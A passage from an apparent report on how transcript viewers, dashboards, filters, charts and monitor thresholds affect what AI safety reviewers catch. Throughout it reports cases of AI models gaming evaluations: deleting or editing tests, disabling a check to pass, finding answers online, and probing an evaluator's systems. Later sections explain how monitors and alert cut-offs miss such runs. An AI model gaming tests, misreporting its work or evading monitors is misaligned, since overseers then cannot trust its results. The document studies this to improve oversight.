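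When participants caught an error, they took 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old (*g* = −0.65), although the interval for this difference includes zero. Across all answers, the new display saved only 12 seconds (*g* = −0.29). When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new display, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the old (*g* = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88). The researchers suspect that this confidence came from the green ticks, which followed the agent's own account of its work and could be wrong.

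The rise in misplaced confidence is the most worrying result for safety review, but it is based on 11 missed errors with each display, and its interval only just excludes zero. All the participants in the three studies worked for a large technology firm. In the last study they could use the web freely, so many redid the task themselves, which the researchers think may have reduced the difference between the displays. The researchers also wrote the annotations by hand, and software might do worse.

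### What a summary leaves out

Several participants in these studies wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it never opened and what it looked for but did not find. A list of steps does not show this. Summaries have a similar weakness, because readers have to notice what is missing. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (Farrag, 2026) measured how often reviewers find such gaps, but the reviewers were AI models, other models marked their reports, and no people took part.

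Google's Elephant-Goldfish Model is a method for reviewing software designs. One AI agent, the elephant, develops a design with a person over a long conversation. A second agent, the goldfish, then reviews the written design without seeing the conversation. Farrag had a model plant nine defects in each of 47 public design documents and scripted a conversation to go with each document. Three of the nine defects were decisions settled in the conversation but missing from the document. For instance, a design might require the software to log events but omit the agreement to turn off writing to disk during tests.

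A reviewer model found 62.4% of the omitted decisions when it had only the document and 94.8% when it also had the conversation. For defects visible in the document itself, such as two statements that contradict each other, it found 88.4% with the document alone and 87.5% with both, so the extra reading barely lowered detection. Farrag also planted requirements that the document got wrong, such as a time limit of five minutes when the developer had asked for 60 seconds. The reviewers found 98.3% of these with the conversation and 0.2% without it. The 0.2% figure is low by design, because Farrag had discarded any such defect that a model could spot from the document alone.

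Reviewers found 62.4% of the omissions without the conversation, which is fairly good news for summaries. Many omissions leave a noticeable gap that a careful reader will question. But even with three separate reviews of each document, reviewers missed 43 of the 141 omitted decisions every time. A team that checks an agent's work by having several people read the same summary should similarly expect them to miss many of the same things.

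A design document, like a transcript summary, leaves out part of a longer record, but the comparison is imperfect. Farrag's conversations were only about 2,000 words long, with every decision stated clearly, once. For 15 of the documents, Farrag stretched the conversation to about 10,000 words, and the reviewer still found 92% of the omissions. Agent transcripts can be much longer and messier, and human readers get tired. The reviewers also came from the same model family as the model that prepared the material, which could have made the defects easier for them to recognise.

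The same study has some evidence that findings get lost when software condenses them. Google's tool reviews a design in five stages and merges the results into one report. That report contained 44.9% of the planted defects. When Farrag counted the stage reports too, the figure rose to 52.0%. Some of this increase is probably spurious, since a longer list gives the judges more chances to credit a match by mistake. Of 282 invented defects, they credited 11 to the final report alone and 24 to the final and stage reports combined. Still, a consolidated report may omit some of what the earlier stages found.

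### How much to show

When runs last for days, there is a strong case for showing less, because the Magentic-UI participants found a much shorter record tiring. But reviewers have little reason to open a folded step unless something on the screen makes them suspicious, which is an argument for showing more.

Much of this conflict disappears if the folded line describes what is inside. As an invented example, suppose a run has 300 folded rows, one of which contains the evidence of a problem, and the reviewer has time to open 30. If each row shows only a count, the reviewer chooses more or less at random and has a 10% chance of opening the right one. If the rows show file names instead, and the name in the bad row would strike the reviewer as odd half the time, the chance rises to about 55%. Reading 300 names at two seconds each takes ten minutes. An agent that gave its files innocent names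 would reduce the benefit. Still, names add only a few words per row, so replacing them with counts saved little space and made runs harder to review.

Human and AI reviewers probably need different defaults. Farrag's AI reviewers read thousands of extra words without getting measurably worse at catching the defects they could already see, so a scanner should generally get the full stored record rather than the condensed version built for a person's screen. For people, a short view with informative labels and a quick route to the full record seems the best guess, although the Magentic-UI studies don't show that it would help them catch more errors.

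A shortened record may not be good enough for some decisions. Claude Code lists the tool calls it recently blocked, and the user can approve a call from that list. Since 30 October 2026, Anthropic has not allowed this approval when the user can't read the whole call, even if only because the terminal window is too short to display it. A transcript viewer could similarly prevent reviewers from marking a run as checked while deletions or changes to tests remain folded. Some reviewers would unfold those steps without reading them, but the steps would at least have been on the screen.

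## Scores, averages and charts

Reviewers can unfold steps only in runs they have opened, and they often choose which runs to open by looking at a dashboard. If the dashboard shows a pass rate by default, the share of tasks that the scorer marked as passed, it gives them little help in choosing. The software scores each transcript as 1 or 0 and averages the scores, which discards information about how each run passed. If the scorer wrongly passes the coding agent that deleted a test, its run counts as a 1, the same as the run of an agent that fixed the code.

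### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each attempt 100 tasks. A pass is invalid if the model earned it without showing the ability the test was meant to measure, for example by finding the answer online.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid passes | 60 | 50 |
| Invalid passes | 0 | 10 |
| Failures | 40 | 40 |
| Pass rate on the dashboard | 60% | 60% |

If the evaluator finds the ten invalid passes and counts them as failures, Model B's score falls to 50%. That may be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Its real ability on these tasks is somewhere between 50% and 60%, and the evaluator would have to close the loophole and rerun the tasks to find out where.

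Error bars don't show whether passes are valid. For a 60% pass rate on 100 tasks, a 95% interval runs from about 50% to 70%, but it accounts only for chance in which tasks were in the test. With 10,000 tasks, the interval would shrink to about one point on either side, but if one in six of Model B's passes were still invalid, its pass rate would be just as inflated.

A scorer's mistake can also produce an invalid pass, even when the model hasn't cheated. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* gives an example from WebArena, a test of agents that use websites. An agent asked how long a route would take answered "45 + 8 minutes", and the scorer accepted this although the right answer was 63 minutes. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports faults in the tasks or scoring of many agent tests.

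### What CAISI found in its old transcripts

In late 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, used a scanner based on a language model to look for cheating in transcripts it had collected for other purposes. People then checked each case of successful cheating. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the counts are a poor guide to how often current models cheat.

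Cybench consists of 40 hacking challenges in which the model must find a secret string. GPT-5 solved three by finding the string or a walkthrough online, and o3 solved one that way. In CVE-Bench, the model must exploit a known vulnerability in a server, and the scorer checks for the effect, such as a crash. Several models produced the effect without using the vulnerability. For instance, GPT-4o was supposed to write a request that put the server into an endless loop, but it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding.

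SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source software. o4-mini passed five of the 498 tasks by overfitting to the tests, writing code that satisfied them without properly fixing the bug. In one case, the bug made a built-in check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check. Removing all five passes would lower its score by about one percentage point.

An error of one point hardly matters to someone who wants to know how well o4-mini writes code. But the same pass rate can be nearly useless to a safety reviewer, who would want to read all five runs because a model that disables a check to get a pass might do the same at work. On smaller tests, invalid passes can also distort the score. CAISI's version of CVE-Bench had 15 tasks, so if a model attempts each task once, a single invalid pass adds 6.7 points.

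The score also hides failed attempts to cheat, which CAISI found were much more common than successful ones. Every model it examined tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, and none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, models edited the tests in a few runs, but the scoring system restores the original tests before it scores the work. This makes the score more accurate, but it also means our coding agent would have received the same score there whether or not it deleted its test.

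CAISI counts a solution as cheating if it goes against what the evaluator intended, even if nobody told the model the rule. The findings are therefore about whether the results were valid. A reviewer still has to read the run to learn whether a model knowingly broke a rule. The scanner may also have missed cases, so the true counts could be higher.

### Leaderboards

A correction of a few points can matter a lot in a ranking. In a 2026 audit of public agent leaderboards, one top entry fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%, and from first place to fourteenth. Thirteen other entries must have scored within that ten-point range, less than a point apart on average. With scores that close, even a correction as small as o4-mini's could move an entry down a place.

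Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, has published its own list of problems. An agent called ForgeCode begins each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. Terminal-Bench changed the scores for those runs to zero. It also removed two other agents, Pilot and OB-1, from the leaderboard. Pilot had come with the test files, which its makers described as an accident, and OB-1 contained encrypted solutions.

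Terminal-Bench now requires a transcript for every passing run, and an AI judge checks each one. This should catch many invalid passes, but the requirement does not cover failed runs, where unsuccessful attempts to cheat would appear.

A "verified" label next to a score can also mean less than it seems to. On the *USACO Leaderboard*, which ranks agents on programming competition problems, it means that the site's team has reproduced the result. This doesn't show that the agent solved the problems itself, because an agent that looks up its answers may well do so again when someone repeats the test.

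### The ranking method is a default too

The order of a leaderboard also depends on how its operator turns results into scores. Arena, formerly LMArena and before that Chatbot Arena, shows people two answers from unnamed models and asks which they prefer. It then fits a Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their scores, β:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

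If voters like long answers with plenty of headings, a model can gain points by writing that way. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced an alternative ranking with style control. It adds terms for style to the formula, which for length alone becomes

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B + γz))

Here *z* is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, and γ is how strongly length sways voters. The magnitude of *z* is about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens (chunks of text) and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, although both pairs differ by 20 tokens. The full version also adjusts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect.

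The adjustment changed the ranking without changing any votes. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. The adjusted ranking isn't necessarily the right one, because a longer answer is sometimes better, for example when it works through a problem step by step. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the effect of length from the effect of quality.

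Style control later seems to have become the default on at least some of Arena's leaderboards. According to an August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), ordinary Bradley–Terry scores became the default for search because style affected votes differently there. That change would have been unnecessary if ordinary scores were already the default everywhere.

Changes to Arena's agent leaderboards are more relevant to safety review. Until October 2026, one of its scores measured how quickly an agent recovered after a command failed. It covered only sessions in which something had gone wrong, so a model got no credit for avoiding errors. An agent that got 20 commands in 100 wrong and fixed each one at once could beat an agent that got two wrong and fixed them slowly. The new score counts failures per command, and according to Arena "many models have shifted". A reviewer who compared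 rankings from September and November without reading the changelog could easily mistake the effect of the new formula for a change in the models.

Arena also changed how it displays uncertainty. Each model now has a unique rank, and a separate "rank spread" shows the best and worst ranks that its confidence interval allows. Suppose three models score 1500, 1495 and 1460, each give or take 10 points. They appear as first, second and third, but the top two both have a spread of 1 to 2, so either could be better. A reader who looks only at the rank column will see a firmer order than the votes support.

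Very different votes can also produce identical rankings. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*. In the first population, 60% of users rank them from *a* to *f* and 40% rank them in the opposite order. In the second, everyone's favourite is *a*, *b* or *c*, and everyone puts *f* fourth. The Bradley–Terry ranking runs from *a* to *f* in both. If users try only the top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favourite, but 40% of the first will have tried only their three least favourite.

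### When a fault affects only some sessions

Averages can hide a serious fault if it affects few enough sessions:

drop in the average = share of sessions affected × drop within those sessions

Suppose an agent handles 2,000 sessions a day and succeeds in 80% of them. A new fault affects one session in twenty and cuts the success rate in those sessions to 50%. The overall rate falls by only 1.5 points, to 78.5%. Chance alone moves the daily rate by about 0.9 points (one standard error), so a single day's figure would hardly stand out. But among the 100 affected sessions, the drop is 30 points, against a standard error of about 4. A chart of those sessions alone would make the fault obvious on the first day.

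The complaints about Claude Code in early 2026 are an example of this problem. Anthropic's April account describes three changes that affected different sessions at different times. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. From 26 March, a fault discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every turn, only in sessions that had at some point been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to write briefly, which lowered the quality of code from those two models and Opus 4.7.

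Together, the changes looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from ordinary variation in user feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product reproduced the problems. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning happened to suppress the idle-session fault in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version.

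A dashboard that split sessions by model and by idle time might have exposed the idle-session fault sooner, but someone would have had to think of idle time as a category. Splitting the data many ways also produces false alarms. If a team checks 20 independent, unaffected groups and each has a 5% chance of looking abnormal, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. So it makes sense for a dashboard to open with a few splits chosen in advance, such as model, software version and session length, and to leave the rest for follow-up.

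Anthropic tested the instruction to write briefly for several weeks before release and saw no drop in its results. Staff later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus models. Displaying the earlier results differently would not have revealed the problem, because the earlier tests had not detected it.

Anthropic's account also adds some evidence that people keep defaults. After lowering the default effort to medium, Anthropic added notices at startup and an on-screen selector to tell users they could change the setting, but most stayed on medium. Some may have preferred it, and the setting controls how much the model thinks rather than what a reviewer sees. Still, the case is relevant because people use this software for work and could easily have changed the setting.

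### Bars, curves and dots

Charts can reveal patterns that an average hides, such as a cluster of suspiciously short runs, but only if their settings allow it. A histogram sorts values into ranges called bins and draws a bar for each. A common default, Sturges' rule, uses about log₂(*n*) + 1 bins for *n* values, which gives 7 bins for 50 values and 10 for 500. The rule assumes that the data follow a bell curve, so it can smooth away the irregularities a reviewer is looking for.

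In *Looks Good To Me*, Correll, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how much such settings matter. They recruited 32 people online and excluded two who got none of the practice questions right. The remaining 30 each saw 81 line-ups of 20 small charts. In every line-up, 19 charts showed 50 random values from a bell curve and one showed data with a flaw. The flaw was a gap where values were missing, a spike of identical values or a clump of outliers, and it involved 10, 15 or 20 data points. The charts were histograms, density plots (smoothed curves) or dot plots (one semi-transparent dot per value), each with three settings. Participants knew which kind of flaw to look for and had to pick the flawed chart, so a random guess had a 5% chance of being right.

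They found the flawed chart in 48.6% of line-ups, with large differences between chart types:

| Chart | Gaps found | Outliers found | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density plot | 43.5% | 64.3% | 56.8% |
| Dot plot | 46.8% | 41.7% | 48.3% |
| Histogram | 25.5% | 39.8% | 40.9% |

Participants found only 7% of the gaps in histograms with the 7 bins that Sturges' rule recommends, barely better than guessing. They found 36% with 14 bins. A gap seldom lines up with a wide bin, so it tends to appear as a slightly short bar, which could easily be due to chance.

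This was the most extreme result in the study, and finer settings are not always better. They clearly helped people find spikes, but settings made no significant difference for gaps once the researchers combined all three chart types. For outliers, the coarsest settings worked better than the finest, mostly because a heavily smoothed density plot turns a few scattered points into a visible bump. The best default therefore depends on which problem a reviewer most wants to catch, and the designers of a general-purpose tool can't know that.

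The study probably makes dot plots look better than they are in ordinary software. In a trial run, the researchers found that dots at one program's default opacity merged into a nearly solid black band, so they tested only fainter ones.

The results may not carry over directly to safety reviewers. The participants were members of the public who rated their familiarity with charts at 2.6 out of 5 on average. An evaluator who knows how long a task should take might do better. But the participants knew that every line-up contained a flaw and what kind of flaw to look for. A reviewer who glances at a chart of run times knows neither, and has no reason to change the number of bins if the chart looks normal.

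In an invented example, 500 runs last up to 100 minutes. Twelve end within a minute because the agent found the answer online, and another 30 take between three and ten minutes. Sturges' rule gives ten bars of ten minutes each, and the first bar holds 42 runs, which looks unremarkable. One-minute bars make the cluster hard to miss, because they show 12 runs in the first minute, none in the next two and then about four a minute.

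Correll and colleagues suggest that software could look for anomalies and warn the user when the current chart doesn't show them. They also suggest combining chart types by default, for example by drawing faint individual marks inside a density plot. In a tool for reviewing AI runs, each mark could link to its transcript, so a reviewer who noticed the twelve short runs could open them from the chart.

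## Sorting, filtering and sampling: which runs get read

Reviewers can start from a chart if it links to transcripts. Without such a chart, most start from a list, and which runs they open depends largely on the list's sort order, the number of rows it loads, the period it covers and which filters are on.

### Lists that show part of the record

When a period contains hundreds or thousands of transcripts, the table on Redpanda's agent platform loads only some of them. A header gives the count, as in the example "Showing 100 of 299 transcripts from 13:17 to 15:16" in Redpanda's *View Transcripts*. The loaded period can be shorter than the one the reviewer selected, so someone who asked for a whole day may see only two hours. In that example, a reviewer who reads all 100 rows and finds nothing has checked about a third of the transcripts, which probably aren't a random sample.

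Other tools narrow the list in ways that are easier to overlook. In Langfuse, a tool for monitoring AI applications, one of the main tables now opens with a filter that leaves out operations nested inside larger ones, including an agent's tool calls. Langfuse (2026) announced the change in July, and it applies to projects that use recent versions of its software. The filter makes top-level requests easier to scan, and reviewers can see and remove it. In LangSmith, a similar product from LangChain, a filter covers only the environment the reviewer has open, not the whole agent. If an agent has separate environments for testing and real use, a search for a forbidden command may come back empty because the reviewer searched the wrong one.

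Time windows have a similar effect. Grafana's *Refine your investigation with filters* describes a tool for tracing ordinary software that displays at most 24 hours of data at a time, although it keeps 30 days by default. A fault that occurs twice a week will therefore usually look like a one-off. Datadog's tracing software has a default rule that keeps a varied set of traces for 30 days. Reviewers can widen a time window, but they can't recover a trace that such a rule has discarded.

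Some organisations tell their reviewers to change the default. Fortify, a program that scans code for security flaws, initially shows its results through a filter called Quick View. The US Department of Veterans Affairs says in *Which Filter Set value should be used* that this filter "hides many issues", and advises reviewers to switch to a fuller view and make it their default.

### Filtering for failures

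Most of these tools make it easy to find things that went wrong. Redpanda has one-click filters for errors and for operations that take more than five seconds, but none for operations that finish unusually fast. The UK AI Security Institute illustrates Inspect's score filter with a list of samples marked incorrect. Reading that list is a sensible way to look for one kind of scorer error, where the scorer rejects right answers because of their format.

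Filtering for incorrect samples hides any run that the scorer wrongly accepted. The coding agent that deleted a test got a pass, so this filter removes its run. The error filter would also miss the run because the delete command worked, and the filter for slow operations would miss it because deleting a file takes only a moment. Sorting by length can also work against the reviewer. Research cited in *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) found that longer runs are often associated with failure, so a list with the longest runs on top will tend to put failures first.

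Reading only the passing runs would also be a mistake. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into the Institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed and the run presumably did too, so a list of passes would have left out the most alarming behaviour in the exercise.

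Reviewers also need to know what "success" means in a filter. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, gives an example of a scan that takes ten shuffled transcripts from evaluations whose status is "success". Here the word probably means that the evaluation finished, whether or not the agent passed. A reviewer who read it as "the agent passed" would wrongly think the scan drew only from passing runs.

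### What a random sample can find

The five SWE-bench Verified runs in which o4-mini overfitted to the tests, out of 498, make a good test case. Suppose a reviewer opens 20 of the 498 at random. To find the chance of missing all five bad runs, place them one at a time. The first has 478 unread places out of 498 to fall into. If it lands in one of them, the next has 477 out of 497, and so on:

P(no bad run in the sample) = 478/498 × 477/497 × 476/496 × 475/495 × 474/494 ≈ 0.814

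So the chance of opening at least one is 18.6%. To raise it to 95%, the reviewer has to open 224 runs (45% of the total), which on average would include only about two of the five.

A reviewer may open a bad run without recognising the problem. If they spot it in 75% of the bad runs they read, the chance that a random 20 leads to a discovery falls to about 14%. A clean sample also leaves room for many bad runs. If 67 of the 498 runs were bad, a random 20 would still contain none of them about 5% of the time. CAISI warns that spot checks may not be enough to catch infrequent behaviour such as cheating, and the 14% chance of discovering a problem that affects 1% of runs supports that warning.

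Now suppose the reviewer uses a filter, and the model has 299 passes and 199 failures (invented figures). All five bad runs are passes because the scorer accepted them.

| Runs in the list | Bad runs among them | Chance that a random 20 include one | Runs to open for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 498 | 5 | 18.6% | 224 |
| 199 failures | 0 | 0% | No number is enough |
| 299 passes | 5 | 29.4% | 134 |

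If the dashboard lists only the failures, the reviewer could read every listed run and still find none of the five. Listing the passes improves the odds, but 134 transcripts is still a lot to read.

All of this assumes that reviewers choose runs at random, which they don't do if they open the first 20 rows. If the list always opens in the same order, a second reviewer who starts from the top will read the same 20 runs and add little. If two reviewers each draw their own random 20, there is a 34% chance that at least one of them opens a bad run. For a routine check, shuffling the list separately for each reviewer would therefore be better than always starting with sample 1, though it would make particular samples harder to find.

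### Does position in a list affect what people notice?

There seems to be no research on the order in which people read AI transcripts. The closest evidence is from code review, in which programmers check each other's changes before adding them to the software. The usual tools list the changed files alphabetically. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) examined 219,476 sets of changes from 138 Java projects. Reviewers had commented on 26,685 of these sets, and files nearer the top of the list received more comments. The correlation between position and number of comments was weak (−0.20), but the pattern remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the change, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test.

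Comments are a poor measure of what reviewers catch, and alphabetical order may happen to put the files that need most discussion near the top. So the researchers also ran an experiment, asking 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files. The first and last files each contained a defect that participants did not know about, and the researchers randomly chose which of these two files came first for each person. One defect was a failure to handle a case described in the code's documentation, and the other was a missing "break" statement that made the program run on into the wrong instructions.

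| Defect | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Missing case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding the missing case were 64% lower in the last file than in the first. Odds are the number of people who found the defect divided by the number who didn't, so they fell from 34/22 to 18/32. This means people found the defect 41% less often when it came last. A later paper misstates this result, saying that defects in the first file were 64% more likely to be detected. The correct figure for the missing case is 69%, and the other defect showed no significant effect.

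The difference between the two defects could easily be chance, so that second result doesn't show that position matters only for some defects. Pooling the two gives a clearer picture. Fifty participants found exactly one defect. If position made no difference, about 25 of them should have found the one in the first file, but 34 did. Participants also had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Over 70% of participants denied that position had affected whether they found each defect, so asking reviewers is unlikely to establish whether the order of a list influences them.

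Evidence from real projects is weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) tracked the files in 330,343 sets of changes and found that the share later needing a bug fix rose from 56.7% for files in first position to 61.5% for files in thirtieth. The difference is small, and some of it may come from the size of the set, since only large sets have a thirtieth file. Size also affected attention, with each extra file in a set lowering any given file's odds of receiving a comment by about 8.7%. At that rate, ten extra files would cut the odds by about 60%.

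Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which 44.6% of reviewers departed from the default alphabetical order, often to start with the largest changes. This is some of the best evidence available on whether professionals stick with a default arrangement.

The files in these studies belonged to a single change, whereas the transcripts in a list are separate pieces of work, so marking student essays is a closer comparison. In *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, Pei, Wang and Li (2023) studied grading at a university that used Canvas, software that lists submissions by surname. Work that graders reached later received lower marks, harsher comments and more student complaints about the grade. When graders worked backwards from Z, the disadvantage moved to students at the start of the alphabet, which suggests that the order itself was the cause. The gap in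 marks between the two ends of the alphabet was small, at around 0.6 points out of 100.

An order effect is likely for transcripts, but its size is unknown. Fregnan's participants had only five files of around 50 lines each, and most probably looked at all of them. Nobody expects to finish a list of 498 transcripts, so a run near the bottom may never be opened, which is a much bigger loss than a few minutes less attention. The grading study suggests that standards may drift across the runs a reviewer does open, but it doesn't show whether a tired safety reviewer would report more problems or fewer. Shuffling the list would stop the same tasks from always coming last, though it wouldn't prevent fatigue.

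### Choosing runs on purpose

A reviewer with time for 20 transcripts can find more problems by looking where they tend to occur than by picking transcripts at random. In April 2026, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI, METR and other organisations published a guide to doing this, *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026). It divides the work into deciding on a purpose, assembling the logs, exploring them, narrowing the question, building a scanner, validating it and using the results. Most of its advice on sampling concerns the exploring step, when people read transcripts themselves.

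They recommend reading both passes and failures, and transcripts of varied lengths, because models can behave differently in long runs than in short ones. Runs that came close to a limit on messages or steps are worth reading because the tools or the task may be faulty. Successes that took suspiciously few steps are also worth reading, since the model may have found a shortcut. They also suggest looking at tasks on which repeated attempts got very different scores, and at cases where a model solved harder tasks but failed easier ones.

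*Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) provides some evidence for the advice about short successes. It found that models taking a coding test called Commit0 could look up the original code in the project's history and copy it. After the test's maintainers removed that history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8% and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, which suggests that it had been fast because it was copying.

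The benefit can be large. Suppose that three of the five bad runs in the earlier example are among the 30 shortest passes. A reviewer who opens 20 of those 30 at random has a 97% chance of opening at least one bad run, compared with 29% for 20 passes of any length. But if none of the five is unusually short, opening only the shortest passes will miss them all. This could happen because disabling a check, as o4-mini did, may take as long as an honest attempt. It therefore seems wise to split the time between suspicious groups and a random draw.

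Dubois and colleagues also recommend oversampling rare groups that matter. Their example is a chatbot for which 5% of conversations involve a mental health crisis. With 2,000 conversations, a random sample of 100 would include about five crises, too few to learn much from. A reviewer could instead read 50 of the 100 crisis conversations and 50 of the other 1,900. Suppose five of the crisis conversations and one of the others contain a bad reply. Weighting each group by its real size gives an estimated 48 bad replies in 2,000 (10% of 100 plus 2% of 1,900), or 2.4%. A dashboard that averaged the 100 reviewed conversations without weighting them would show 6%, more than twice that rate, because crises are overrepresented in the sample.

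To cover more transcripts, they suggest reading only the start and end of some of them. A reviewer who read our coding agent's transcript this way would miss that it deleted its test, because that happened midway through the run. They do say that people should read some transcripts in full.

Inspect Scout, the tool used in the guide, stores most of the information these rules need. The fields listed in Meridian Labs' *Transcripts* include whether the run succeeded, how many messages it contained, how long it took and any limit or error that ended it, so a reviewer can easily filter for short passes. Finding passes that are odd in other ways takes more work. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding runs from 0 to 100 on how the agent approached the task, including whether its steps came in a plausible order. Sorting passes by such a score, lowest first, would move lucky or dishonest ones nearer the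 top.

Reviewers can use Hodoscope, a tool by Zhong and colleagues, without knowing in advance what cheating looks like. It splits runs into single actions, groups similar actions together and puts first those that one model performs much more often than the others. In three tests, reviewers following this order would have reached the first confirmed case of misbehaviour at action 1, 3 and 4 on average, compared with 6, 29 and 91 under random sampling. Because the method relies on differences between models, a shortcut that every model takes would not stand out. Sorting can also be slower than random sampling. In the second test, reviewers would have needed 87 actions on average if the actions had been grouped in a different way.

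### Incomplete runs

In their guide's running example, Dubois and colleagues check whether results on the Cybench hacking challenges are valid. They filter out empty and incomplete runs before anyone reads a transcript, but note that whether to exclude such runs depends on the goals of the analysis.

Leaving out unfinished runs is often reasonable. An empty log contains nothing to read. If a network failure stopped a run halfway, counting it as a failed attempt would understate the model's ability, and the evaluator can repeat the run. Someone measuring how often a model refuses a task may also prefer to count only finished attempts.

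The case for dropping incomplete runs is weaker when the reviewer is looking for safety problems, because the agent may have caused the interruption. It might have shut down the process that was running the test, or done something so alarming that a person stopped it. Suppose 20 of 500 runs are incomplete, and five of them contain a serious problem, as do five of the other 480. Dropping the incomplete runs removes only 4% of the data but half of the problems. The filter is also a poor fit for the worked example, whose purpose was to find faults in an evaluation, because a faulty evaluation is likely to produce runs that don't finish. If the software counts runs that hit a limit as incomplete, the filter will also remove some of the runs that Dubois and colleagues recommend reading.

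A team can exclude runs from its statistics and still review them. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs with labelled faults, leaves truncated and unreadable runs out of its default data but keeps them in a separate group for review. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a safety test for agents, a person examines any run in which a problem during execution had an unclear effect on the result.

A team can at least record which runs it dropped and why. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) started with 345,667 runs, ended with 27,803, and logged a reason for every exclusion. It dropped about 43,000 runs for having fewer than five events or fewer than five steps that could be labelled. That makes sense in a study of how agents typically behave, but a safety reviewer who inherited the final set would not see the shortest runs, including any suspiciously quick successes.

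## Alert thresholds and rare events

An alert queue also leaves out transcripts. A monitor typically scores each transcript for how suspicious it looks and raises an alert if the score passes a preset threshold. The other transcripts stay in storage, where the analyst has no particular reason to open them. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides in advance roughly how many real problems the analyst won't see and how many harmless transcripts the analyst will have to read.

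### The price of a strict threshold

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 transcripts, 10 contain a real problem. A monitor catches 90% of those 10 and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It raises 9 correct alerts and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990), and it misses one bad transcript. Only about 4% of the alerts are correct (9 of about 209).

This is a good monitor. One in 23 of the transcripts it flags is bad, compared with about one in 1,000 transcripts picked at random. Most alerts are still false because harmless transcripts outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1, so flagging 2% of the harmless ones produces far more alerts than catching 90% of the bad ones.

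If the scores of bad and harmless transcripts follow two bell curves of equal width, as in the earlier account of sensitivity and criterion, the monitor's *d′* is about 3.3 whatever the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmless transcripts flagged | Bad transcripts caught, of 10 | False alerts | Alerts that are real | Reading time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 10% | 9.8 | 999 | 1% | 84 hours |
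| Original | 2% | 9.0 | 200 | 4% | 17 hours |
| Strict | 0.2% | 6.8 | 20 | 25% | 2 hours |

Moving from the original threshold to the strict one saves 15 hours but misses about two more bad transcripts. That may be acceptable if the bad transcripts contain clumsy shortcuts, but not if one contains an attempt to disable the monitor. If the organisation uses a single threshold for everything, it accepts the same odds of missing either kind.

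False alarms also do more harm when the monitor interrupts the work. OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running agents that can pause a session and ask the user to look more closely. The user can resume the work if the alarm was false. In a replay of situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. But the user is also waiting for the work to finish, and after a run of false alarms may resume it without looking.

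Staffing probably determines many alert thresholds. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) gives an example in which security tools produce 442,000 false alerts an hour, enough to need more than 37,000 analysts on every shift. An organisation with five analysts will tend to raise the threshold until five people can clear the queue, regardless of how many real incidents it then misses.

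### Three scores and a cut-off

CAISI used a scanner with a threshold of this kind when it found o4-mini disabling a check. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how the scanner works. Three language models each read the transcript, along with a list of known ways to cheat on that test and examples of what does and doesn't count as cheating. For each kind of cheating it detects, a model gives a confidence score from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the relevant messages. The software combines the scores, and CAISI's published results include only detections with an average of 5 or more.

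A detection that three models score 5, 5 and 5 appears in the published results, but one they score 10, 2 and 2 doesn't, because its average is 4.7. The score of 10 indicates certainty, and that model may have detected something the other two missed. The published results don't show how many detections fell just short of the threshold.

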